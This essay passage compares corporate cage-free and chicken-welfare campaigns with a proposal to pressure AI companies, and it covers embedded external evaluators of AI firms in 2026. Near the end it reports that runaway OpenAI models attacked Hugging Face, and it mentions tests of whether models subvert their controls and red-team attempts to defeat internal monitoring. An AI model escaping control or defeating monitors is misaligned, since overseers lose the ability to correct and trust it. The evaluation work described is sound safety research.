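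According to the EA Forum post *Finally some good news*, other companies were waiting to see whether the campaign would succeed before deciding whether to follow. Animal Equality immediately called on Kroger and Target to follow. In May, protesters gathered against Kroger in Chicago and Atlanta, and Kroger issued its statement, which repeated the 70 per cent target and gave no date for the rest. In October, Cervini (2026), in *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement*, was still asking Animal Equality's supporters to put pressure on the company. Kroger did not follow within minutes or weeks, as competitors once did, though half a year is not long for a fight with America's largest supermarket chain.

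The difference may be that matching a competitor now costs more. In 2016 Kroger could match Target, which had pledged two months earlier, by announcing a date nine years away. To match Ahold Delhaize in 2026, Kroger would have to publish a sales target for that same year and start taking cheaper eggs off its shelves. An early win over one company is less of a threat to the others when they are trying to avoid the cost of the change itself.

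Faunalytics suggests that campaigners pressure a stubborn company's business partners, much as Ray Rogers pressured J.P. Stevens's bankers. It also warns that each remaining company may take more work, because the ones that were easiest to persuade have already changed.

### The Better Chicken Commitment

Pledges for chickens raised for meat have done far worse. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 6 per cent of the Better Chicken Commitments due by the end of 2025, and 76 per cent of the companies with those deadlines had not reported any progress. More than 350 other pledges are due in 2026.

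The overall rate was only 6 per cent mainly because of North America, where companies had fulfilled 1 per cent of the pledges due, compared with 35 per cent in Europe. If nearly all the pledges came from these two regions, these rates imply that about 15 per cent of them were European. Even in Europe, the rate was half that for egg pledges, of which companies there had kept 70 per cent.

A company has to meet all five of the commitment's requirements, on space, barns, slaughter, breed and audits. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all five only about a third of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a company that cares about one requirement probably cares about the rest, but a single very difficult requirement can still prevent the company from fulfilling the pledge.

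Here that requirement is the breed. Slower-growing chickens eat more feed and take up barns for longer, so each farm produces less meat. Many British companies have given their chickens more space and better conditions but resisted changing the breed. Retail Insight Network's *European hotels and retailers advance on chicken welfare commitments* also identifies breed as a continuing problem. It reports on 76 companies that had published their progress, most of which had not fully met even the easier requirements. Ten fully complied on natural light, nine on enrichment such as perches, and eight on stunning birds with gas before slaughter.

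The parts also involve different businesses. A buyer has to find a breeding company that supplies the right birds, a farmer who will give them more room, a slaughterhouse with the right equipment and an auditor to check it all. If one supplier refuses, the work of the others may not count. A cage-free pledge, by contrast, mostly requires a farmer to change a barn.

A demand with many parts is also harder to campaign for. Unlike a picture of a cage, a picture of a fast-growing chicken doesn't show what is wrong. A company that has installed windows in its barns can truthfully advertise an improvement, and most customers won't know that windows alone don't fulfill the pledge.

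Cost explains less than it first appears to. Estimates put the extra cost of producing chicken to the standard at 6 to 22 per cent, which overlaps with the 8 to 19 per cent for cage-free eggs. A similar percentage increase would still affect a restaurant chain that mainly sells chicken more than one that uses eggs in a few breakfast dishes. Campaigners have also had less time to work on chicken, because work on cage-free eggs began years before the Better Chicken Commitment appeared in 2016.

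The Netherlands shows that a demanding standard can succeed. Faunalytics reports that the whole Dutch chicken industry now meets the Beter Leven ("better life") standard, which goes further than the Better Chicken Commitment, and attributes this to cooperation along the supply chain. Chicken breast from slower-growing breeds costs Dutch shoppers about one to two dollars more per pound. Because breeders, farmers and supermarkets changed together, no company had to build a supply chain alone or explain why its chicken cost more than its competitors'.

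Unilever signed the Better Chicken Commitment in 2017 but later withdrew, citing supply problems, when it was only 14 to 20 per cent of the way to meeting the farm requirements. It also dropped its global egg pledge. Compassion in World Farming asked it to restore both pledges and publish a timetable.

### What laws add

A supermarket that pledges to stop selling eggs from caged hens risks losing customers to competitors in the same state that still sell them. A state ban on selling those eggs removes that risk because it also applies to companies that never made a pledge. Companies that did make one can't avoid the ban by withdrawing it.

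Ten American states have banned battery cages, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both. Ohio only stops new egg farms from installing the cages. A ban on keeping hens in cages changes farms within the state, but shops may still be able to bring in eggs from caged hens elsewhere unless the state also bans their sale, as California did.

Laws also make it harder to tell what pledges have achieved. IHG counts hotels in places that regulate eggs towards its progress, and a national supermarket chain sells more cage-free eggs when another state bans eggs from caged hens. Some companies may have kept part of a pledge only because the law required it.

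In the other forty states, companies can still decide for themselves. European campaigners hope to end that choice across their continent. The European Union already bans battery cages, but 135.2 million hens, 34.5 per cent of its flock, were living in the roomier enriched cages in 2025. *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* (Harvey, 2026) reported on 11 November that the EU planned to ban those too.

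FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports the likely timetable from a leaked draft of the European Commission's proposal. New and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect. Existing farms would have 12 years, or until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. The Commission expects to present the proposal on 9 December 2026, and its departments can still change the text before then. Britain is considering a faster schedule, with no new enriched cages from January 2027 and none at all from January 2032.

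The Commission estimates that the draft would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, a third of it from a separate plan to end the killing of male chicks. It expects shop prices to rise by about 0.53 per cent. This is far below Kroger's 30 per cent, but Kroger compares one cage-free egg with one ordinary egg, while the Commission appears to spread the cost over a market where almost two-thirds of hens are already out of cages.

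End the Cage Age, a coalition of animal groups, welcomed the plan but called 12 years "far too long". Humane World for Animals' *EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering* announced a campaign in November to get strong legislation from the Commission by the end of the year. A company with a 2025 pledge might use the law as an excuse to wait until 2040. The law might also lead farmers to build cage-free barns sooner, since few will want to invest in cages they will have to remove.

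The draft reportedly sets comparable welfare standards for imported poultry products, which would make it harder for foreign farms to undercut European ones with caged eggs. But old cages can be exported from Europe, and according to Faunalytics, farms in Africa already buy cages that European farmers are no longer allowed to use.

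## What studies show about the campaigns' effects

After companies made their pledges, American farmers moved tens of millions of hens out of cages over the following years, though they might have moved some of them anyway. A campaign helps hens only if the company would not have made the pledge without it, the pledge changes what farmers build, and the hens are better off in the new barns. Anyone who wants to copy the method also needs to know what it cost.

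### Did campaigns cause the pledges?

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, examined the American pledges in *Cause Area Report* (Capriati 2018). The report concluded that campaigners were responsible for the pledges. Its evidence was the pledges' timing, joint press releases and a period when nobody was campaigning.

Pledges often followed soon after pressure, as Costco's did in 2015. The fast-food chain Chick-fil-A moved faster. The Humane League had been emailing the company about its competitors' policies and had mentioned that it might start a campaign. In March 2016 the group wrote to say that Kroger had pledged, and Chick-fil-A announced its own pledge the next day.

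Taco Bell, Dunkin' Donuts, Kraft Heinz and several other companies announced their pledges jointly with animal groups. This is good evidence that the companies had negotiated with the groups, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have refused to pledge, since a company that had already decided to pledge would still want an animal group to praise it.

Capriati counts the quiet period after Burger King's 2012 pledge as two cases, one of companies failing to copy a leader and one of pledges stopping when campaigns stopped, but it was a single episode. It was also less quiet than Capriati suggests. Mendez and Peacock (2023) report in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* that Aramark followed Sodexo with a pledge on shell eggs in 2013.

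The return of campaigning in 2015 also coincided with other changes. California's new rules took effect that January. Between December 2014 and June 2015, bird flu led to the deaths of more than 50 million American chickens and turkeys, including 12 per cent of the laying flock. Ordinary eggs became so expensive that cage-free eggs cost little more, and more shoppers bought cage-free. Farmers had to replace their flocks, so it may have been a good time to build different barns.

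Capriati relied largely on an account of why the campaigns succeeded that Bollard wrote for Open Philanthropy, the campaigns' biggest funder. Capriati discloses that Open Philanthropy also funded Founders Pledge. To judge The Humane League's own contribution, Capriati picked six cases at random from the group's own list of achievements. The random choice stopped anyone from selecting the most flattering cases, but a list of achievements leaves out failed campaigns. The group also warned that companies it had campaigned against were unlikely to give it a reference, so Bollard was the only referee.

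Capriati allowed for some of this by giving The Humane League modest credit, estimating that the group brought Chick-fil-A's pledge forward by one year, Subway's policy on meat chickens by a year and a half, and Chipotle's by six months. Bollard had assumed that the campaigns as a whole brought pledges forward by five years, which he considered conservative.

Faunalytics finds such case studies persuasive but says they cannot establish cause and effect or separate the effects of campaigns from those of consumer demand and wider industry trends. Mendez and Peacock found that each additional pressure campaign was associated with about 4.5 additional pledges across the countries they studied. This fits the campaigners' belief that one public campaign leads to several privately negotiated pledges. But the campaign figures come from Chicken Watch, so they seem to include only campaigns that succeeded.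 Groups also tend to campaign and negotiate in the same countries at the same time.

The campaigns very probably caused some of the largest pledges, because companies such as Costco had publicly refused before they agreed. Nobody knows how many of the smaller companies would have pledged without the campaigns.

### Forty-four countries over thirteen years

Mendez and Peacock, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected figures for 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 to find out whether pledges change how farmers keep hens. For each country and year they recorded the share of hens living cage-free, the number of pledges companies had made there so far, whether a law against cages was in force, and how many birds had died because of bird flu. They left Germany out of the main analysis because it has many pledges but imports many of its eggs, so a German pledge may move hens out of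 cages in another country.

In simplified form, their model is:

*cage-free share = country's usual level + effect of the year + (a × pledges) + (b × law) + (c × birds killed by flu)*

The country's usual level accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as shoppers who care more about hens, and the effect of the year accounts for anything that happened everywhere at once. The number *a* measures how much a country's cage-free share rose, on average, with each new pledge. Mendez and Peacock estimate *a* at 0.035 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. A hundred pledges would therefore be associated with a rise of 3.5 points, plausibly between 1 and 6.

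Even a small increase in the cage-free share can affect many hens. On this estimate, the 16 new pledges that companies made in Canada in 2017 would raise the share by 0.56 percentage points, or about 147,000 of the country's 26 million hens.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, if companies make pledges where cage-free eggs are already becoming common. To test for this, the researchers used pressure campaigns as a stand-in for pledges, reasoning that a protest outside a restaurant affects farmers only through the restaurant's pledge. They found no sign of reverse causation, but the test would miss it if campaigners prefer countries where farmers are already going cage-free.

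A bigger difficulty is that the result depends on the type of model. The researchers preferred a curved model, with good reason, because it keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100 per cent and a straight line may not. In the curved model, pledges have a clear effect, while a law adds only 0.04 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. A second curved model gave a similar figure for pledges, 0.028 points. When the researchers fitted straight lines instead, the effect of a pledge fell to 0.014 points and was no longer statistically significant, while a law added a statistically significant 5.2 points. A reader who trusted the straight-line models would conclude that laws work and that pledges may not.

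The study is a poor test of laws' effects because it treats the European Union's ban on battery cages the same as a ban on all cages. Moving hens to enriched cages does not increase the share of hens that are cage-free.

The researchers couldn't weight companies by size, so the study counts a small hotel's pledge the same as Walmart's. This probably makes the average effect look smaller. They also had no figures for the extra price of cage-free eggs in most countries, which may make it look larger. The data end in 2018, before most of the pledges' deadlines. The researchers have "moderate confidence" in their findings, which is more cautious than Faunalytics' description of the study as clear evidence that pledges are driving real change.

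The researchers also disclose ties between their institutions and The Humane League, which posted the study plan on its website before they had finished the study. This left them less room to choose a method afterwards that would give favorable results, and they list where they departed from the plan.

An effect of this size would not be unusual. Mendez and Peacock cite research that found companies' promises to stop deforestation either reduced it slightly or had no measurable effect, and that codes of conduct for suppliers generally brought small gains for workers.

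### How much of the American rise came from laws

About 6 per cent of American hens were cage-free in 2015, and Faunalytics puts the latest figure at 46 per cent. The study's average of 0.035 percentage points per pledge doesn't fit this rise well. Chicken Watch listed more than 413 American pledges by the end of 2018, which at that rate should have raised the cage-free share by about 14 points, but the share had risen by only about 12 since the start of 2016. Karolina Sarek, another researcher, tried to allow for prices, demand, bird flu and earlier trends, and estimated that pledges raised the share by between 2.1 and 10 points from 2005 to 2018.

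The cage-free share then rose by another 28 points, although the number of American pledges had reached only about 500 by 2022. The extra pledges would account for about 3 of those points. Most of the later rise probably came from state laws and from farmers building barns to meet pledges that companies had made years earlier.

Saulius Šimčikas, also of Rethink Priorities, estimated the laws' effect in *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent* (2019). Californians ate the eggs of about 39 million hens, or 12 per cent of the American flock. Washington, Massachusetts and Oregon, which had also passed laws, had 5.7 per cent of the country's population. If people there ate as many eggs as other Americans, the laws in all four states would make about 17.7 per cent of the country's eggs cage-free. Some shoppers elsewhere had bought cage-free eggs before the campaigns,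 so he guessed that 18 to 26 per cent of the country's eggs would have been cage-free without any corporate campaigns.

Subtracting that from 46 per cent leaves 20 to 28 percentage points for pledges and everything else, or 64 to 90 million hens in a flock of about 320 million. Šimčikas had estimated that American pledges, if companies kept them all, would free 160 to 210 million hens that would otherwise have stayed in cages. Companies have therefore freed roughly 40 per cent of that number. Even this may be too high, because six more states have passed laws since he made his estimate.

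People in the industry seem to fear laws more than pledges. Faunalytics' *The Animal Agriculture Industry’s Perspective On Advocates & Cage-Free Reforms* reviewed a small sample of trade publications and found that state laws worried producers most. One writer predicted that a dozen such laws would "bring the industry to its knees". Faunalytics also reports that research on hotels in nine countries identified regulation as the main reason they switch to cage-free eggs. Few guests choose a hotel for its eggs, so a hotel that breaks its pledge loses little business.

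But the campaigns may deserve some credit for the laws, so crediting only the laws in those ten states could understate what the campaigns achieved. Josh Balk, who worked on both the campaigns and the laws for the Humane Society, said that legislators want to know what companies are doing and companies want to know what legislators are doing. A supermarket that has made a pledge also has less reason to oppose a ban.

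### Chicken-years per dollar

Šimčikas also tried to work out what the campaigns had bought. He included every group's cage-free and meat-chicken campaigns from 2005 to 2018, in all countries, and used this formula:

*chicken-years per dollar = (chickens affected × follow-through rate × years of impact) ÷ cost*

A chicken-year is one year of one chicken's life under the promised conditions. The follow-through rate is the share of the promised chickens that get those conditions, unlike the fulfilment rate, which counts pledges.

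He estimated that the pledges covered 240 to 390 million hens that would otherwise have been in cages, and that 48 to 84 per cent of them would benefit. He expected the effect to last between 4 and 36 years, with an average of 15, before a law, a bankruptcy or a change in diets made the pledge irrelevant. He put the cost of the cage-free campaigns, including undercover investigations, at $36 to $84 million. For these and the meat-chicken campaigns combined, he estimated 9 to 120 chicken-years per dollar. All these ranges are his own 90 per cent confidence intervals, and many of the numbers behind them are educated guesses.

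The table gives the hen-years per dollar at three follow-through rates. This simplified example assumes that the pledges cover 300 million hens and the campaigns cost $60 million, or one dollar for every five hens. The middle rate uses the 64 per cent of pledges that companies had fulfilled by February 2026, and the lowest is the rough American figure worked out above.

| Follow-through rate | Effect lasts 4 years | 15 years | 36 years |
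|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 17 | 63 | 151 |
| 64% | 13 | 48 | 115 |
| 40% | 8 | 30 | 72 |

Halving the follow-through rate halves the result, but even the worst case in the table leaves eight hen-years per dollar. The number of years credited to the campaigns matters more and is more disputed. Capriati credited The Humane League with speeding up policies by at most a year and a half, and still estimated about 10 hen-years per dollar for that group.

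Using his most pessimistic value for every input at once, Šimčikas estimated that cage-free campaigns produced 5.5 hen-years per dollar. The estimate fell to 3.7 if the meat-chicken campaigns achieved nothing, then to 2.7 when he added the cost of campaigns for state laws and the budget of a charity evaluator, and to 1.25 when he added another $200 million for enforcement.

The main estimate includes almost no spending on making companies keep their promises. Compassion in World Farming reckons that following up a pledge costs as much as winning it, and on that basis the main result should be halved. Early forecasts of follow-through were pessimistic. Open Philanthropy reported Sarek's finding that four large food companies had kept only about half of their social-responsibility pledges since 2000, and her conclusion that slightly under half of companies making new animal-welfare pledges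 would keep them.

The estimate for meat chickens now looks too high. Šimčikas expected about 24 per cent of those chickens to benefit, but companies had fulfilled only 6 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2025. This also affects later reports that used his range. *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* (Pelos, 2022) describes the range as 9 to 120 years of hen life, although it includes chickens raised for meat.

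None of this shows what additional spending would achieve. Šimčikas measured an average over years when campaigners could choose the easiest companies and had an unusually good demand to make. He warned that companies learn how to deal with campaigns and that few other demands may be as cheap, easy to check and easy to explain as getting rid of cages. But some of the money went on building organisations and skills that later campaigns can use.

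### Are hens better off in aviaries?

Chicken-years don't measure how much each hen's life improves. The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, tries to measure this by adding up the hours that chickens spend in four grades of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Estimates based on its work suggest that cage-free housing and the reforms for meat chickens each reduce suffering by 30 to 60 per cent. If so, the improvement over the 48 hen-years in the middle of the table prevents about as much suffering as completely sparing hens 14 to 29 years of life in a cage.

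The main argument for aviaries is that they give hens about twice as much space as battery cages and let them walk, perch, nest and bathe in dust. Experiments suggest that hens value these activities, since hungry hens will sometimes give up access to food to do them.

The main doubt is whether more hens die in cage-free housing. In the industry coalition's experiment on a farm in the American Midwest, 11.5 per cent of hens died in the aviary and 4.7 per cent in the cages. But an analysis of ten studies found similar average death rates in the two systems, though the rates varied more among aviaries. A government survey of American farms in 2013 found that 4.7 per cent of cage-free hens had died by 60 weeks, compared with 5.2 per cent of caged hens. Many of the aviaries in these two sources, however, were on small farms that probably took better care of their hens than a large producer would.

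More hens may die while farmers are learning to run an aviary, which would explain most of these figures. Pelos likewise links higher injury rates in cage-free barns to inexperienced operators. Most of the experts Open Philanthropy consulted expected deaths to fall with practice but remain somewhat higher than in cages. The British and Canadian experts tended to think that a small difference in deaths would not outweigh the benefits of moving freely. Capriati accepted this view but estimated a 5 to 10 per cent chance that the reforms The Humane League campaigned for would do harm.

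The gain from going cage-free is also smaller if companies would otherwise have adopted enriched cages. Some farmers have built cage-free barns while still using their old cages, which could temporarily increase the total number of hens.

The number of birds is a more serious problem for meat chickens. An industry source claims that slower-growing chickens yield less usable meat for their weight, so farmers would have to raise about 14.5 per cent more birds to produce the same amount. If even the improved lives contain more suffering than pleasure, the extra birds cancel some of the gain. But higher prices may lead people to eat less chicken, which would reduce the number of birds.

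### Reform or abolition

Some animal-rights advocates would reject the campaigns even if everyone agreed that cage-free hens suffer less. They want people to stop using animals for food, and they argue that bargaining over cages implies there is an acceptable way to keep and kill a hen. A shopper who sees "cage-free" on a carton may assume that the hens live well and stop worrying about them. The egg industry would then be harder to abolish than if it had kept its cages. PETA, a large animal-rights group, opposed a California ballot measure on farm animals that other groups were campaigning for.

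The worry about shoppers has some support. A Faunalytics study found that Facebook comments on companies' cage-free announcements were more positive than comments on other subjects. Faunalytics took this as a reason to continue the campaigns, but an abolitionist could equally conclude that companies are winning goodwill for an industry that still kills billions of male chicks a year because they can't lay eggs.

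Reformers reply that few shoppers feel guilty enough about eggs to need a label to reassure them. Those who want reassurance can already find it in phrases such as "all natural", which appear on meat from ordinary factory farms. Reformers also point out that they kept asking for more after winning one change, as they did with the Better Chicken Commitment.

That is a better answer to the claim that reform makes campaigners complacent than to the claim that it makes the public complacent. To test the second claim, researchers would have to find out whether people who hear about cage-free pledges then eat more eggs or lose interest in stronger laws. Šimčikas thought complacency might do a lot of harm and higher egg prices a lot of good, but he did not know which effect was larger.

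The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because so many animals are involved. In the middle case in the table, the cage-free pledges together improve about 2.9 billion hen-years. The world has about 7.5 billion laying hens, according to Pelos, so if reform delayed the end of egg farming by one year, it would add 7.5 billion hen-years, more than twice as many as the pledges improve. The benefit would be just as large if reform brought the end forward by a year. Neither side has good evidence for such an effect, while the hens that have left their cages are easy to count.

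## The 2023 proposal to use the method on AI companies

In August 2023, AI safety had many researchers and a few protesters, but almost nobody whose job was to keep up pressure on a particular company. In *Corporate campaigns work*, Harris (2023) proposed filling that gap by copying the animal movement. Tyler Johnston, who had recently left The Humane League to explore the same idea, replied within six hours. His persistent worry was that an AI company might have far too much to lose by giving in, whereas food companies give in because cage-free eggs cost them little.

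### What Harris proposed

Harris began with the record of the food campaigns, which looked better in 2023 than it does now because the 2025 pledges were not yet due.

Harris had also studied other social movements and gave four examples of pressure that seemed to have worked. Anti-abortion activists disrupted abortion services in the United States, and death penalty opponents disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs. Campaigns probably sped up the adoption of Fair Trade certification by Starbucks and other chains. Prison riots and strikes seem to have led to new rules for prisoners. Only the Starbucks case closely resembles an egg campaign, in which a consumer brand adopts a standard for its suppliers. Activists who obstruct a supply can succeed without any company agreeing to change, and prisons don't depend on customers.

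The essay's main point was that AI safety had research institutes and small protest groups but nothing in between. The institutes, such as GovAI, advised companies and governments. The protest groups included PauseAI and the Campaign for AI Safety, whose British petition had 38 signatures at one count, compared with 374,791 for a petition by The Humane League's British branch. Harris wanted an organisation with permanent, full-time staff that targeted companies instead of consumers or governments and was willing to be confrontational if friendly meetings failed. The essay named nine animal groups of this kind and no AI group.

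Harris advised such a group to start meeting companies early instead of perfecting its demands first. The essay also suggested that AI safety groups, which had money but lacked experienced campaigners, could pay to borrow some from animal groups, which had less money. Johnston later founded The Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies.

### The cost of giving in

Johnston's work at The Humane League had convinced him that a company's decision was mostly arithmetic. In his view, a company gives in when

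*expected cost of resisting the campaign ≥ expected cost of complying*

Resisting can lose a company customers, make its employees unhappy, strain its relations with business partners and make new laws more likely. The main drawback of complying is the price of the change. Johnston called the rule an oversimplification and said it came from experience, not data analysis. He also noted that complying can bring good publicity, and that a company may refuse because it fears looking like an easy target.

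Suppose a restaurant chain buys 50 million eggs a year, and cage-free eggs cost 2 cents more each. Complying would cost $1 million a year, or $5 million over five years. The chain's executives estimate a 30 per cent chance that the campaign will catch on and cost the chain $20 million in profit, and a 70 per cent chance that it will die down after wasting $500,000 of staff time. The expected cost of resisting is $6 million plus $350,000, or $6.35 million, which is more than the cost of complying, so the chain signs. If the price difference were 3 cents an egg, complying would cost $7.5 million and the chain would resist.

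Suppose campaigners ask an AI company to delay the release of each new model for eight weeks of outside testing. The testing costs $5 million, but the executives see a 5 per cent chance that a competitor will use the delay to take customers for good, at a loss of $40 billion. That risk adds $2 billion to the expected cost of complying. A campaign ten times as damaging as the one against the restaurant chain would cost the company $63.5 million, about a thirtieth of the amount that would make complying the cheaper option.

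The restaurant chain can work out the most that cage-free eggs are likely to cost it, but the AI company has to guess what its lead is worth. If the guess were $400 billion, the campaign would have to be ten times larger again. Johnston doubted that the cost to the AI company had any upper limit. He cited Google, which had more than 90 per cent of the web-search market and still went into "code red" when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing.

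Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, but this limit is not much help to campaigners because it can be so high. Before Anthropic's share sale in 2026, *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion.

A better reply is that the cost of complying depends on the demand as well as the industry. If campaigners asked the same AI company only to publish its test results, complying might cost it a few million dollars and cause no delay, and the $63.5 million campaign would be more than enough. Johnston's objection assumed that meaningful safeguards are expensive, and he hoped friendly persuasion could get companies to adopt the cheap ones.

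His rule also explains why the AI protests of 2023 had little chance of moving a company. Johnston observed that the protesters made a radical demand, that companies stop training large models, but used milder tactics than many of The Humane League's. Meeting the demand would have hurt a company far more than the protests would. The Humane League, by contrast, had used harsh tactics to win a fairly cheap change.

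### Does a race help the campaigners?

Harris answered the same day that campaigners could use the race to their advantage. If falling slightly behind hurts a company so much, then anything that might slow it by a few months, including a campaign, is a powerful threat. In September Johnston wrote that he had become much less certain of his objection.

In the invented example, eight weeks were worth $2 billion to the AI company, or $250 million a week. If the campaign distracted managers and deterred recruits, slowing the company by two weeks, resisting would cost $563.5 million. That is nearly nine times as much as before, but still little more than a quarter of the cost of complying. Making each week worth more wouldn't close the gap, because delay would become more expensive whether the company resisted or complied. If a week were worth $2.5 billion, resisting would cost about $5 billion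 and complying about $20 billion.

When the stakes are this high, the company compares the delay a campaign would cause with the delay from meeting its demand. Harris's answer works if the campaign would cause the longer delay. That is plausible when campaigners want the company to publish a document, but hard to believe when they want it to stop training models.

The number of companies the campaigners target also matters, because a delay hurts a company mainly when its competitors aren't delayed too. The table shows where company A would stand relative to its competitors if resisting a campaign delayed any company by two weeks.

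| Situation | Easy demand (takes 1 week) | Hard demand (takes 8 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is targeted, and it resists | 2 weeks behind | 2 weeks behind |
| Only A is targeted, and it complies | 1 week behind | 8 weeks behind |
| All are targeted, and all resist | Level | Level |
| All are targeted, and only A complies | 1 week ahead | 6 weeks behind |
| All are targeted, and only A resists | 1 week behind | 6 weeks ahead |
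| All are targeted, and all comply | Level | Level |

Company A does better to accept the easy demand and refuse the hard one, whatever its competitors do. Targeting every company doesn't change that, but it weakens the threat Harris had in mind, since nobody falls behind if every company loses two weeks. It also removes the main drawback of the hard demand, as long as every company complies. But each company would be tempted not to, because one that openly refused would get six weeks ahead, and one that only pretended to comply would get eight. Companies that jointly promised to comply would therefore need someone to check that they did.

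Targeting every company is also harder than the table suggests. A small group that could slow one company by two weeks probably couldn't do the same to five, and some competitors may be in countries where the group has no supporters. Harris suggested choosing a company with other products to protect. Research on anti-abortion boycotts suggested that boycotting everything one company sells may work better than boycotting one type of product from every company. By that reasoning, Microsoft might be more vulnerable to a campaign about Bing's chatbot than OpenAI would be to one about ChatGPT.

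Events in September 2026 suggest that AI companies will sometimes act together. Runaway OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then proposed that leading AI companies let outside auditors work inside them. IT之家 reports that two of his biggest rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, supported the idea. The attack seems to have done more than any campaign to bring this about.

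That month OpenAI and Anthropic had also both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for desired results, to improve safety. Cotra (2026) mentions this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and adds that a number of the industry's researchers and leaders had come to favour slowing AI development soon. Companies evidently don't treat every week of delay as ruinous, at least when they choose the delay themselves.

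Greg Colbourn, another commenter on Harris's essay, had predicted something like this change of mood. He argued that AI companies should be easier to persuade than food companies because campaigners could appeal to self-interest rather than goodness. If advanced AI could kill everyone, the people building it would be protecting their own lives too. But an executive who fears extinction may still refuse the hard demand if competitors would carry on. Colbourn himself doubted that companies would stop without regulation and international treaties.

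### A demand that someone can check

Johnston also worried that campaigners did not yet know exactly what to ask for. Many of them wanted outside audits, but a company cannot commit to an audit until somebody decides what it tests, who carries it out and which models it covers. Johnston had found that food businesses were happy to make vague statements about their commitment to animal welfare, but much more reluctant to promise to meet the egg industry's written cage-free guidelines, which could expose them to legal liability. He feared that AI companies' promises, including a recent set made with the White House, were mostly vague too.

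Harris agreed that campaigners should watch out for vague pledges but, unlike Johnston, didn't think the problem made campaigns less promising. Johnston also saw a danger in waiting, because companies might find safeguards much harder to adopt by the time people worked out which ones were needed.

Chicken campaigners had faced a similar problem when they wanted companies to use slower-growing breeds but did not know which were best. They asked companies to pledge to use, by 2024, breeds approved by the certifier G.A.P., which was waiting for the results of research with the University of Guelph. This let companies commit before anyone knew which breeds were best, without letting them pick whichever breeds suited them.

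Johnston wanted an AI company to be able to make a similar promise, that it would put all its future models through tests approved by a trusted certifier and publish the results. Harris asked whether ARC Evals or Apollo Research, two groups that test AI models, could be that certifier. Johnston compared them instead to Cooks Venture, a company that developed slower-growing chickens. A food company would not want to promise to buy from one breeder forever, and campaigners would worry that the breeder's standards might slip. He wanted a separate body, with few conflicts of interest, that could approve tests from any developer.

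The chicken example has since become less encouraging. Most companies missed their deadlines for the Better Chicken Commitment, although they knew which body would approve the breeds. A certifier can make clear what a company has promised, but the company still has to pay for the changes.

Johnston's proposed promise would also have become outdated if it had covered only tests of finished models, the kind outsiders usually ran at the time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo now wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Unlike a cage-free promise, which still means the same thing after ten years, a promise to run a particular AI safety test may be outdated within three.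 This strengthens the case for a certifier, which could update the tests without campaigners having to win a new promise.

### The evaluators of late 2026

ARC Evals became an independent non-profit in December 2023 and took the name METR. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced an agreement that gives METR the deepest access outsiders have had so far. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

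METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can remove only information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. IT之家 reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

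METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Campaigners can use a finding like that to hold the company to its own standard.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing four narrower arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's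 largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

None of these groups is the certifier Johnston wanted, because they run their own tests and no higher body decides which tests are good enough. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early even to talk about auditing. AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra would like evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. That would do part of a certifier's job, but campaigners would still lack a passing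 standard that they could demand companies meet.

A common test is beginning to develop. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR also took part in three-week attempts to defeat the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and later at OpenAI. A campaigner could make a specific demand that a company repeat these exercises every year and publish the results. But METR would then both run the tests and set the standard, the combination Johnston wanted to avoid.

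*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. The complaint about size may matter less over time, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

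The point that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given is harder to answer. In September, a month before it announced METR's new access, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. A farm can also leave a certification scheme, but it must then take the label off its products, and an AI company that turns away an evaluator loses nothing as visible.

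### Promises made for show

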